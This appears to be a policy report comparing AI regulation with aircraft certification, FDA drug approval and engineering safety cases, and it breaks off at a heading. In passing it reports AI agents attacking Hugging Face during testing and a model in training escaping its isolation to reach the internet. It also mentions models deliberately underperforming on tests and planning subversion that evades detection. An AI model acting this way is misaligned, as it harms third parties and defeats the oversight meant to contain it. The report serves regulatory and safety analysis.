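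Boeing's engineers classified a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major hazard, two steps below catastrophic, because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. That classification allowed a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A congressional inquiry later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

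The FAA left much of the checking to Boeing. It relies on designees, who are people and organisations in the industry that may perform tests and issue approvals on its behalf. One reason is that the FAA's certification service has just over 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts to oversee every civil aircraft product in the country. For the MAX, Boeing employees acting as designees approved the safety assessment that covered MCAS, and the FAA's own specialists never fully understood the function. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

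In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. On both flights a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the crew could not regain control. Between the crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA reminded pilots how to stop the unwanted stabilizer movement but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A manufacturer must show that its aircraft is safe before certification, but afterwards the aircraft can fly until the regulator stops it. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so, and lifted the order 20 months later.

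Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* presents the MAX as a failure of self-regulation under competition, because Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus. This is fair for the parts that the FAA had delegated. But the law required certification, and the aircraft was certified. How much a certificate can be trusted depends on how independent the people examining the evidence are. The written safety rule was more dependable, because its ban on single failures would have ruled out the one-sensor design without any calculation if Boeing had classified the hazard as catastrophic.

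Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. It also stops the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. According to the notes in *49 U.S.C. Chapter 447*, Congress also repealed a provision on certificates for design and production organisations, which would have let approved companies certify their own compliance. As the Act also instructed, the FAA's guidance now puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. The agency considers it infeasible to quantify pilot error, so manufacturers must verify that crews will notice a warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time.

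### What AI regulators could borrow

On 17 September 2026, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, suggested that AI might eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, industry figures said this could involve an international body that sets rules and national regulators that enforce them. Dennis Yap, who runs a Singaporean AI start-up, wanted the strictest rules for the largest companies, just as an Airbus A380 is regulated more strictly than a radio-controlled plane. Jonathan Zhang of the Singapore AI Association thought AI could make the same progress in much less time than aviation, which took most of the 20th century. That seems optimistic. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law, pointed out in the same article that everyone agrees aircraft safety must be rigorous, but there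 is little agreement on how far to prioritise safety in AI.

Accident investigation would be easier to copy than certification, because it wouldn't require anyone to know how to prove a model safe. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN body, investigators try to find out what happened and prevent a repeat, without assigning blame. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built can take part. Indonesia led the Lion Air investigation with American help, and Boeing had no veto. By contrast, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation and on incomplete data. A law could require AI companies to keep complete records of their agents' actions, much as airliners carry flight recorders, and to give independent investigators access to those records after a serious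 incident.

Investigations can take a long time to change the rules, though. The FAA's 2024 revision answered recommendations that American accident investigators made in 1999, 2002 and 2014. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a lesson that took 25 years to become a rule would be of little use to them.

AI regulators could also borrow the ban on single failures, because it doesn't depend on a failure rate. They could require that no one mistake, such as a badly configured network, be enough to let a model out of its test environment. Reviewers would then look for causes that could make several safeguards fail at once. If a company uses one copy of a model to watch another, both copies may have the same fault, so the watching copy may add very little protection. The attack on Hugging Face showed that many copies of a model can go wrong together.

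European regulators have begun adapting certification to machine learning. Guidance that EASA published in 2024 deals with systems that assist pilots or work alongside them, such as software that recognises a runway in a camera image. Because nobody can trace the numbers inside such a model back to written requirements, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test how well the model handles new examples. The guidance covers only models that have stopped learning before approval. This method is promising for a system with one narrow job, but it would be much harder to apply to a frontier model that customers can use for almost anything.

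### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

A type certificate applies to a fixed design, and a large enough change requires a new one. AI companies often retrain their models, and their customers connect them to new tools and instructions that can change what they do. A company can partly manage this difficulty by freezing a version of a model. Copies of that version will match more exactly than any two aircraft, so production approval would be almost unnecessary. But approving the frozen model would provide little assurance about how it behaves once someone gives it internet access and a week to work alone.

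Aircraft engineers can list what each system is for and ask what happens if it fails. Developers of a frontier model have no such list, because they keep discovering abilities they didn't plan. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents used skills that OpenAI was deliberately testing, but against a target it had not intended. An analysis of failed parts would have missed this because no component broke. Even with a well-understood machine, experienced engineers can misjudge how serious a failure would be, as they did with the MAX.

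An airliner's flight manual sets limits on speed, altitude and weather, and the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft's systems work within them. Trained pilots keep the aircraft inside those limits. The public can type anything into a chatbot, and some users will try to make it misbehave.

Certifiers also have decades of accident data. The British regulators who worked on Concorde could start from a known rate of severe accidents and estimate how many came from system faults. To derive a similar limit for AI, a regulator would need to know how often models cause catastrophes, what share of those a developer could prevent, and how many ways one could happen. There has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate the first figure, and nobody has a complete list of the ways one could happen. A regulator could still choose a limit, as Russell does when he compares AI with nuclear power,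 but developers would have no accepted way to calculate whether a model met it.

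## How medicines are approved

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI models, wants AI to go through an approval system like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines, as Shibu reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). Medicine is more like AI than aviation is in one respect. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft system will fail from the failure rates of its parts, but chemists can't predict all of a drug's effects on a person from its molecular structure. The FDA therefore relies on experiments with the finished product, first in animals and then in people.

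### The disasters of 1937 and 1961

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors gave to children with strep throat. The company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company had sent 633 crates around the country before anyone tested the product and found diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died. No law required a safety test, and the FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had mislabelled it an "elixir", a word reserved for solutions containing alcohol.

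Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could go ahead. The law didn't require companies to show that a drug worked.

Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe from the late 1950s, turned out by 1961 to cause severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. It was not yet on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had found the application inadequate and kept asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. Even so, *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the country. The manufacturer had given doctors tablets as experimental supplies, which the law allowed without the FDA's permission.

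The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 dealt with both weaknesses. A company could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA hadn't objected, and the agency gained control over tests in people. Companies also had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective. The statute defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. A well-controlled investigation compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, so testimonials from doctors aren't enough.

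The FDA usually wants more than one such investigation, and its *Step 3* calls for data from two large controlled trials. A useless drug might have a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in a single trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance in both of two independent trials. Since 1997, Congress has allowed the agency to accept one trial if other evidence confirms it.

The FDA requires proof that a drug works, then decides whether its benefits justify its known harms. The "substantial evidence" standard applies to effectiveness. Companies must also test a drug's safety by every reasonable method, but the law has no equivalent rule requiring two controlled trials to prove a drug harmless, and few drugs could meet one. People who cite medicine as a precedent for proving AI safe sometimes miss this difference.

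### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company starts with laboratory and animal studies, which show roughly how poisonous a compound is and what doses might be tolerable. Before giving the compound to people, the company files an Investigational New Drug application containing those results, manufacturing details and a plan for each study. The FDA has 30 days to review it. The agency can order a clinical hold, which stops or delays the research, if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or the investigators are unqualified. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments on how to improve the trial.

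| | People | Length | What researchers mainly learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase 1** | 20 to 100, often healthy | Several months | How much the body tolerates, and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| **Phase 2** | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about side effects, and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| **Phase 3** | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps, and its less common or slower harms | 25–30% |

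By the FDA's figures, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. All 100 had looked promising enough in animals for a company to pay for human trials. Early tests are evidently a poor guide to what a drug will do in patients.

In phase 3, researchers normally assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison, which may be an existing treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill). Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from the drug, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in health between them to the drug.

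The company then applies to sell the drug, and a team of FDA specialists usually has six to ten months to decide. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians, explains that the agency studies full reports of the company's research and weighs benefit against risk. The agency does not run the trials itself. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, contrasts AI companies that test their own products with drug companies that hold trials under the FDA's framework. Drug companies also pay for and organise the tests of their own products, but they are more constrained than AI companies because they must submit their plans beforehand and open their data to reviewers who can refuse approval.

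The FDA accepts more risk from drugs that treat more serious illnesses. A cancer drug that causes vomiting and nerve damage may still be worth taking, but a headache pill with the same effects would not be. The FDA can also change its judgement. In 2016 it warned that fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics doctors had prescribed for decades, could cause disabling and possibly permanent side effects. It advised against using them for minor infections when patients had other options, but left them available for serious ones.

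After approval, the company may run phase 4 studies with several thousand people, and doctors and patients can report suspected harms. The FDA can change the label, add a boxed warning (its most serious kind) or seek to take the drug off the market.

### What a trial with no injuries can rule out

Suppose 1,500 people take a new drug during its trials and none suffers liver failure. The drug might still cause liver failure in one person in 500. If it did, the chance that all 1,500 people would escape it is 499/500 raised to the power of 1,500, or about 5%. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than about 1 in 500. An approximation called the rule of three gives the same answer by dividing three by the number of people tested.

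If a trial finds no cases of liver failure in 1,500 people, it can rule out only rates above about 1 in 500, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a drug with five million users would cause 10,000 cases. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the company would have to test 30,000 people without a single case, ten times the size of a large phase 3 trial. Even honest and careful trials will therefore miss some rare harms, which will come to light only after approval, when far more people take the drug. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that passes a safety test many times in a row.

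A drug can also make a common illness more common, which is often harder to notice. Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in the United States in 1999 and was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. In 2000 a trial with about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it.

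Merck ran a trial with about 2,600 people to find out whether its painkiller Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at a rate of about 15 per 1,000 people a year, compared with about 8 per 1,000 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after millions of people had used it. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect Vioxx.

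A typical trial before approval could easily have missed the danger. If 750 people had taken Vioxx for six months and 750 a placebo, those rates would have produced about six events in the Vioxx group and three in the placebo group. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

Only 4.2% of the drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market, according to *How safe are new drugs?*, which cites a figure of 2.9% (16 of 548) for the United States. In 2007, Congress tried to speed up the discovery of harms by giving the FDA stronger powers to demand studies after approval and change labels. A review of 560 drugs found no overall change in the time before the first safety action, although some kinds of action came earlier, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

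### Approving a bad drug and holding back a good one

A regulator can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by rejecting or delaying one that would have helped. The Mercatus Center, a policy institute sympathetic to free markets, stresses that excessive strictness harms patients both by delaying today's drugs and by leading companies to develop fewer in the future. It puts the cost of getting a drug through the process at over $1.1 billion.

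The victims of approving a harmful drug are more visible than the victims of delaying a good one. A child injured by thalidomide can be identified and can appear before a congressional committee. Someone who dies of heart disease a year before a better drug arrives usually never knew about the drug. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore lean towards delay, even when delay kills more people.

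In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effects of the 1962 amendments. He used data from before the law to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on market size, then predicted how many would have appeared without the law. The actual number was less than half his prediction. He also found little evidence that the missing drugs would have been worse than those approved, and concluded that patients had lost more in new treatments than they had gained in protection.

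Critics objected that this method attributes to the law the effects of everything the prediction left out. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and researchers may have exhausted the easier discoveries. Peltzman also inferred a drug's value partly from its sales, although Congress had acted because it doubted that doctors could tell from experience which drugs worked. Economists later compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. The number of new drugs for a given amount of research fell in both countries, but it fell further in the United States. This suggests that the law reduced innovation but caused only part of the decline that Peltzman attributed to it.

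In the 1980s drug companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, pressed the FDA to move faster. One result was accelerated approval, which the agency introduced in 1992 for serious illnesses. It lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that researchers expect to predict real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they fail.

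Accelerated approval gives dying patients a chance at treatment they would otherwise miss, but the follow-up can be slow. In 2011 the FDA used it to approve Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. Results from a larger trial showed in 2019 that the drug didn't work, but the agency didn't force it off the market until 2023. To withdraw a drug already on sale, the regulator has to overcome objections from a company with revenue to protect and from patients who believe the drug helps them. Anyone proposing provisional approval for AI models should expect similar resistance.

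### What happened when the FDA had to decide by a set date

Congress tried to shorten reviews with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies would pay fees to let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the agency would aim to decide 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offered a significant advance, and twelve months for others, later cut to ten. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

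The deadlines also created a natural test of what happens when a date, rather than the evidence, prompts a decision. Nothing about a drug changes on the last day of its tenth month under review, but the FDA risked losing funds if it missed too many deadlines. If that pressure led reviewers to approve drugs too early, those approved just before a deadline should have caused more problems later than those approved at other times.

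Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Carson Ezell, looked for this pattern with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They published their results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, and the Harvard News Office (2008) summarised them. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a boxed warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. Vioxx was one of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline (*News Briefs*).

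The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, few drugs approved at other times would have been available for comparison.

Carpenter issued a correction that summer. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, which narrowed the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. He admitted overlooking four or five boxed warnings but said some were also missing from the FDA's own records. The percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few classification errors could change the result considerably. Only 88 of his 314 drugs counted as near a deadline, so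 he and Throckmorton must have sorted the approvals differently.

In the 2008 study, drugs approved after the deadline did better than those approved just before it, perhaps because reviewers had used the extra months to resolve their doubts. This is evidence against the idea that drugs approved just before the deadline did worse only because difficult drugs take longer to review. If that were the reason, the drugs that missed the deadline, presumably the most difficult of all, should have turned out worst.

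*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the work with more data, starting with the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate dropped steeply after the deadline. Approvals of earlier drugs did not cluster this way. When Congress moved the standard deadline from twelve months to ten, approvals in the tenth month jumped.

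Researchers followed drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, adjusting for the disease, the novelty of the treatment and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The researchers suspected that staff had too little time at the end to settle warnings and risk-management plans.

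In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already written to the journal about the 2008 study, so he was defending his agency's record, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. The rush before deadlines is hard to doubt, because it appeared with the deadlines and shifted when they did. It is less certain that the rush led to more dangerous approvals, though the evidence leans that way.

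If an AI law gave officials 90 days to review a model and treated silence as approval, as the 1938 drug law did, a developer could benefit from submitting evidence that took longer than that to understand. With a minimum waiting period, by contrast, the regulator could still say no when the period ended. The FDA studies are evidence against rushing a decision, but they don't test whether a compulsory wait would produce better evidence.

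### What AI could take from drug approval

Requiring approval before sale gives companies a strong reason to cooperate. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that drug companies must satisfy the regulator before they can sell anything, whereas rich technology firms often budget for fines as a normal expense. A company that expects to earn $1 billion a month from a model won't change its plans over a $50 million fine, but it will answer a regulator's questions if it can't sell the model until it does.

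Control over trials may matter as much as control over sales. Thalidomide harmed Americans during testing, and OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face during testing. *Certified Safe* takes most of its design from aviation, but its proposed "Training Authorization" resembles permission to begin trials in people. Before training a model, a developer would have to describe it, estimate how its abilities would grow and agree on security measures. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned use inside companies among the main obstacles, since a regulator can more easily spot a product on sale than a model running on its maker's computers.

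Weighing benefits against risks would be harder to copy. In *Lessons from the FDA Model*, the AI Now Institute argues that regulators must judge safety and effectiveness together, and that AI policy has concentrated on risk while neglecting whether the systems work. But as Ball's objection to licensing implies, a frontier model has no single purpose like treating a named disease, so reviewers would not know which benefit to weigh against its risks. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for illnesses it was not reviewed for, but a trained professional still has to decide that the patient needs it.

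Drug trials also depend on a known dose. Reviewers can conclude that 25 milligrams a day is acceptable and 100 is not. The nearest equivalent for AI might be how long a model works alone, how many copies run at once or what tools they can use, and customers can change all of these quickly. A regulator could limit these, but a test of one copy working for an hour may be a poor guide to how a thousand copies would behave working together for a week.

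Finding a control group is a more basic problem. Researchers can randomly give some volunteers access to a model and see whether they get further with a dangerous task than volunteers without it. But they can't randomly assign half of humanity to a world without the model. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the victims may never have used it, so comparing users with non-users would miss the harm. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the people who take it, so a trial with a few hundred patients can limit the damage. A single failure by an AI model could affect millions of people who were never in a trial.

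AI models also change faster than medicines. A molecule approved in 1990 is the same molecule today, and evidence about it keeps accumulating. The three trial phases take about two years at the quickest, and the review takes another six months or more. An AI company would have replaced its model several times by then, and nobody knows how much of the evidence about one version applies to the next. A company could still release a model in phases, perhaps starting with a few hundred monitored users.

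In some cases, an AI model might be easier to recall than a medicine. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons of poisonous sulfanilamide. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in minutes. But if the company has published the weights, or someone has stolen them, copies may be spread around the world with no way to recover them.

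## What a safety case for a frontier model contains

A safety case is an operator's written explanation of why its own installation is safe enough to run. Nuclear and oil regulators began asking for safety cases because no two reactors or platforms were quite alike, and general rules missed the dangers peculiar to each. Developers of frontier models face a more severe form of this problem. An aircraft manufacturer can look up what its brakes and doors must withstand, and a drug company knows roughly what kind of trial the FDA will accept, but the developer of a frontier model has no such rules to follow.

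### Nuclear reactors and Piper Alpha

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The method became much better known after the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers on the oil platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The platform's firewalls could resist a fire but not an explosion, and neighbouring platforms fed the blaze by continuing to pump into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha. The disaster killed 167 people, most of whom died from smoke.

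Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before the fire and missed the weaknesses that proved fatal. In 1990, Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this compulsory. After a transition period, nobody could run a platform in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its case.

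The operator had to identify whatever could cause a major accident and show that it had made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An operator can't refuse a £1 million blast wall merely because it values the wall's expected benefit at £900,000.

Under a rule-based system, the regulator might require a firewall that resists flames for two hours. The operator installs one and an inspector checks it, but neither has to consider what an explosion would do to it. An operator writing a safety case must show that the people behind the wall would survive an explosion. It chooses how to protect them, perhaps by strengthening the wall or moving the living quarters, and the regulator judges whether its reasoning holds. Aircraft certification combines the two approaches,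 since the FAA sets the limit of one in a billion and the manufacturer supplies an analysis showing that its design meets it.

Letting the operator choose suits a technology that changes faster than officials can write rules, which is one of the main reasons Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for AI. It also makes the regulator's job harder. An inspector can see that a firewall is missing, but finding a gap in a 500-page argument requires understanding the installation nearly as well as the people who built it.

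### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a claim. For an offshore platform, the claim might be that "people can survive in the living quarters for two hours after a fire starts", and the evidence might be a laboratory report that the outer wall withstood a furnace for that long. Someone still has to argue that heat and smoke could get in only through the wall, and that the furnace was as severe as any fire likely on the platform, because the report alone doesn't establish the claim.

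Engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason why the argument might fail. The claim about the living quarters could fail, for example, because smoke enters through the ventilation or because an explosion breaks the wall before the flames reach it. Other defeaters are problems with the evidence, such as the laboratory having tested a different wall from the one on the platform. The writer can respond to a defeater by adding evidence, changing the design or making a more modest claim. If none of these works, the doubt stays on record and the decision-maker has to accept it or refuse to go ahead.

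A real case divides its main claim into sub-claims, and divides those again until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. Engineers often draw the result as a diagram. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one such format, Goal Structuring Notation. A diagram makes it easier to spot a claim that has no support, or one that has a test result but no explanation of why the result is enough. Feakins and colleagues found the second fault in a published template for AI safety cases, which placed evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two.

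The case must also state its scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. For an oil platform, these might include the number of people on board. For an AI model, Buhl and colleagues would include who can use it, what safeguards are in place, and how much anyone may improve it before the developer has to write a new case.

### A safety case for a hypothetical model

Suppose a company has finished a model and wants to sell access to it online. The main claim of its safety case is that doing so will not significantly raise the chance of a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion of damage over the next 12 months. The case covers the model only while it runs on the company's own servers with the tools the company provides. If someone steals the weights, or the company lets customers retrain the model, the case no longer applies.

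| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has found every important way the model could contribute: by helping amateurs, by speeding up experts, or by attacking on its own | Workshops with security specialists, records of past attacks, an outside review | A route that nobody thought of |
| Each route includes a step that is hard today, such as finding unknown flaws in a well-defended network | Studies of the costliest past attacks | Attackers get in with a stolen password instead |
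| The model can't perform that step | 60 attempts on a realistic copy of a corporate network, all unsuccessful | Real attackers try far more often, or real networks are weaker |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Specialists trained away its refusals, gave it hacking tools and spent three weeks improving their instructions | A better technique exists, or the model held back |
| Nobody will improve the model enough within 12 months to change this | The gains that new tools brought to earlier models, plus a safety margin | A new tool brings a larger gain |

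If all five sub-claims are true, attackers with access to Model A are about as likely to succeed as attackers without it. A reviewer would then check where this reasoning could fail.

The network test is weaker than it looks. Sixty failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 5%, by the rule of three that statisticians use for drug trials. At 5%, an attacker who paid for 1,000 attempts could expect 50 successes. The testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to show that the attacker should expect no more than one. Running that many tests is tedious but affordable, so the company can fix this part of the case.

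The list of routes is harder to fix because no one can prove it is complete. Before July 2026, few reviewers would have thought to include agents that attack another company to learn how a test is scored.

The weakest part of the safety case is probably the claim that the testers drew out the model's full ability. If they didn't, 3,000 failures are no better than 60 as evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The safety margin for future improvement would also be wrong, because the company would have measured it from too low a starting point. The best evidence available is that the testers tried hard and their scores stopped rising, which could mean that they had reached either the model's limit or their own. A model that recognises a test may also underperform deliberately.

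Even a safety case with no obvious gap leaves considerable doubt. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of five sub-claims, and her doubts about them are independent, she can be only about 77% sure that all five are true.

Even slight doubt about a safety case's argument can prevent the case from showing that a risk is very small. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Suppose reviewers are 99% sure that a developer's argument is sound, and think that if it is unsound, the chance of such an event is 1 in 1,000 per year. Their 1% doubt then contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, which is 100 times the limit. A developer could still claim to meet the limit, but a case like Model A's would not support that claim.

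### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Model A's case rests on the claim that the model could not do the harm even if it, or someone using it, tried. Joshua Clymer and three co-authors call this an inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) and distinguish it from three other kinds. A control argument holds that measures around the model would keep it from doing the harm, whatever it is able or inclined to do. A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could do the harm but reliably won't. In a deference argument, the developer relies on another AI system, which people have reason to trust, to judge that the model is safe.

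Inability is the easiest of these to test, and most developers relied on it in 2024. That year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that arguments based on capability tests were enough for existing models, because those models could not cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. It expected more capable models to need other arguments. By July 2026, some models needed them for hacking, since nobody could honestly have written Model A's case for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

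An inability argument fails once the model becomes capable of the harm, and more testing can't change that. Companies bring that point closer by improving their products. For example, customers pay for a model that can find and fix mistakes in software, and such a model can usually find mistakes to exploit too. The argument may last longer for some harms than for others, so a developer could still argue that its model can't help with biological weapons after giving up that claim for cyberattacks.

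For a trustworthiness argument, the developer needs evidence about what the model is disposed to do. A real attempt to gather some began in November 2026, when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, agreed to test four claims about OpenAI's models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists them:

- training did not reward the models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- demanding tests do not provoke subversion;
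- the models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Finding no subversion in tests or in daily use is good evidence that there was none if the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, but much weaker evidence if a model could plan it undetected.

A deference argument, which relies on an AI adviser's judgment of whether a model is safe, might become necessary if models grow too complicated for people to assess. Reviewers could first check the adviser's verdicts on questions that people can still answer, and rely on it for harder ones if its record was good. But the adviser might be reliable only on questions that people can check. Its developer would also need grounds for trusting it. Those could come from another AI adviser, but people would eventually have to establish for themselves that at least one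 model in the chain is trustworthy.

### What AI developers have produced so far

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post on AISI's website, that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". They don't know how to word the main claim, how to quantify their confidence in an argument, or how far a test result applies beyond the test. AISI has therefore focused on sketches, which set out a possible argument for a particular system with guesses where the evidence should be. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* reports that researchers who work on the method, asked by email, disagreed about whether it would make frontier AI much safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports only that some developers have begun exploring documents inspired by safety cases.

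OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

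The documents would cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model during training, and how it watches for trouble. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains that before a run starts or continues, someone from outside the training team writes a dissent report on any holes in the case, with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check that the case is valid.

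Under the guidance, a safety case can also fail during training. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. OpenAI had just discovered such a problem. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on 20 September a model in training used a faulty network setting to get past its isolation and gain limited access to the internet. This would have invalidated any safety case that relied on that isolation the same day.

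The guidance OpenAI published in September is mostly a list of good practices. By Buhl and colleagues' definition, it is not yet a safety case, because it doesn't explain why the practices together would make the risk acceptable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidance covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

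OpenAI added some of the missing detail on 18 November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off test environments, practical use by employees, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It needs better evidence that the model behaves well before giving the model wider access. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee, so it is unclear which decisions anyone outside the team must review.

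The driverless truck company Aurora has a more mature safety case. Its main claim is that Aurora's trucks are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. To support this, Aurora argues that the trucks drive well in normal conditions, stay safe when a part fails, and withstand misuse and attack. It also argues that the company learns from experience and is organised in a way that deserves trust. Outside auditors have examined the case. Aurora completed it for one route, between Dallas and Houston, before sending out trucks with nobody on board in spring 2025.

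Texas did not then require a regulator to accept the safety case, so Aurora itself decided when it was good enough. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because some parts were prototypes. Aurora agreed, though it maintained that the trucks didn't need one.

Like an aircraft manufacturer, Aurora makes a product that does a single job, and it can compare that product with the accident record of human drivers over billions of miles. The company also chooses which roads its vehicles use and what weather they drive in. A developer of a general-purpose model could come close to these conditions only by selling the model for one narrow use, which few developers would want to do.

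### Criticism from safety engineers
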